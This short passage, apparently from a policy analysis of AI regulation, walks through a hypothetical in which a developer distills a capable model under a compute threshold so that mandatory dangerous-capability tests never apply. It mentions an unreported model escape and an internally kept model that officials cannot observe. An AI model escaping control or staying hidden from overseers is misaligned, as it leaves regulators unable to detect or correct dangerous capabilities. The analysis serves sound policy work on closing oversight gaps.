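Now suppose the developer distills an equally capable model using only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the compute trigger, so the developer has no legal duty to run the tests, and the dangerous skill may go undiscovered. If the escape also goes unreported, officials first hear about the model in month 5. A trigger based on the developer's research spending would restore the early duties if the developer spent enough.

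If the developer instead keeps the original model for its own research, everything up to month −1 happens as before. The model has no outside users to count, and its effect on jobs is unlikely to show up in industry statistics. Officials have only the compute estimate, the test results and whatever incidents come to light.
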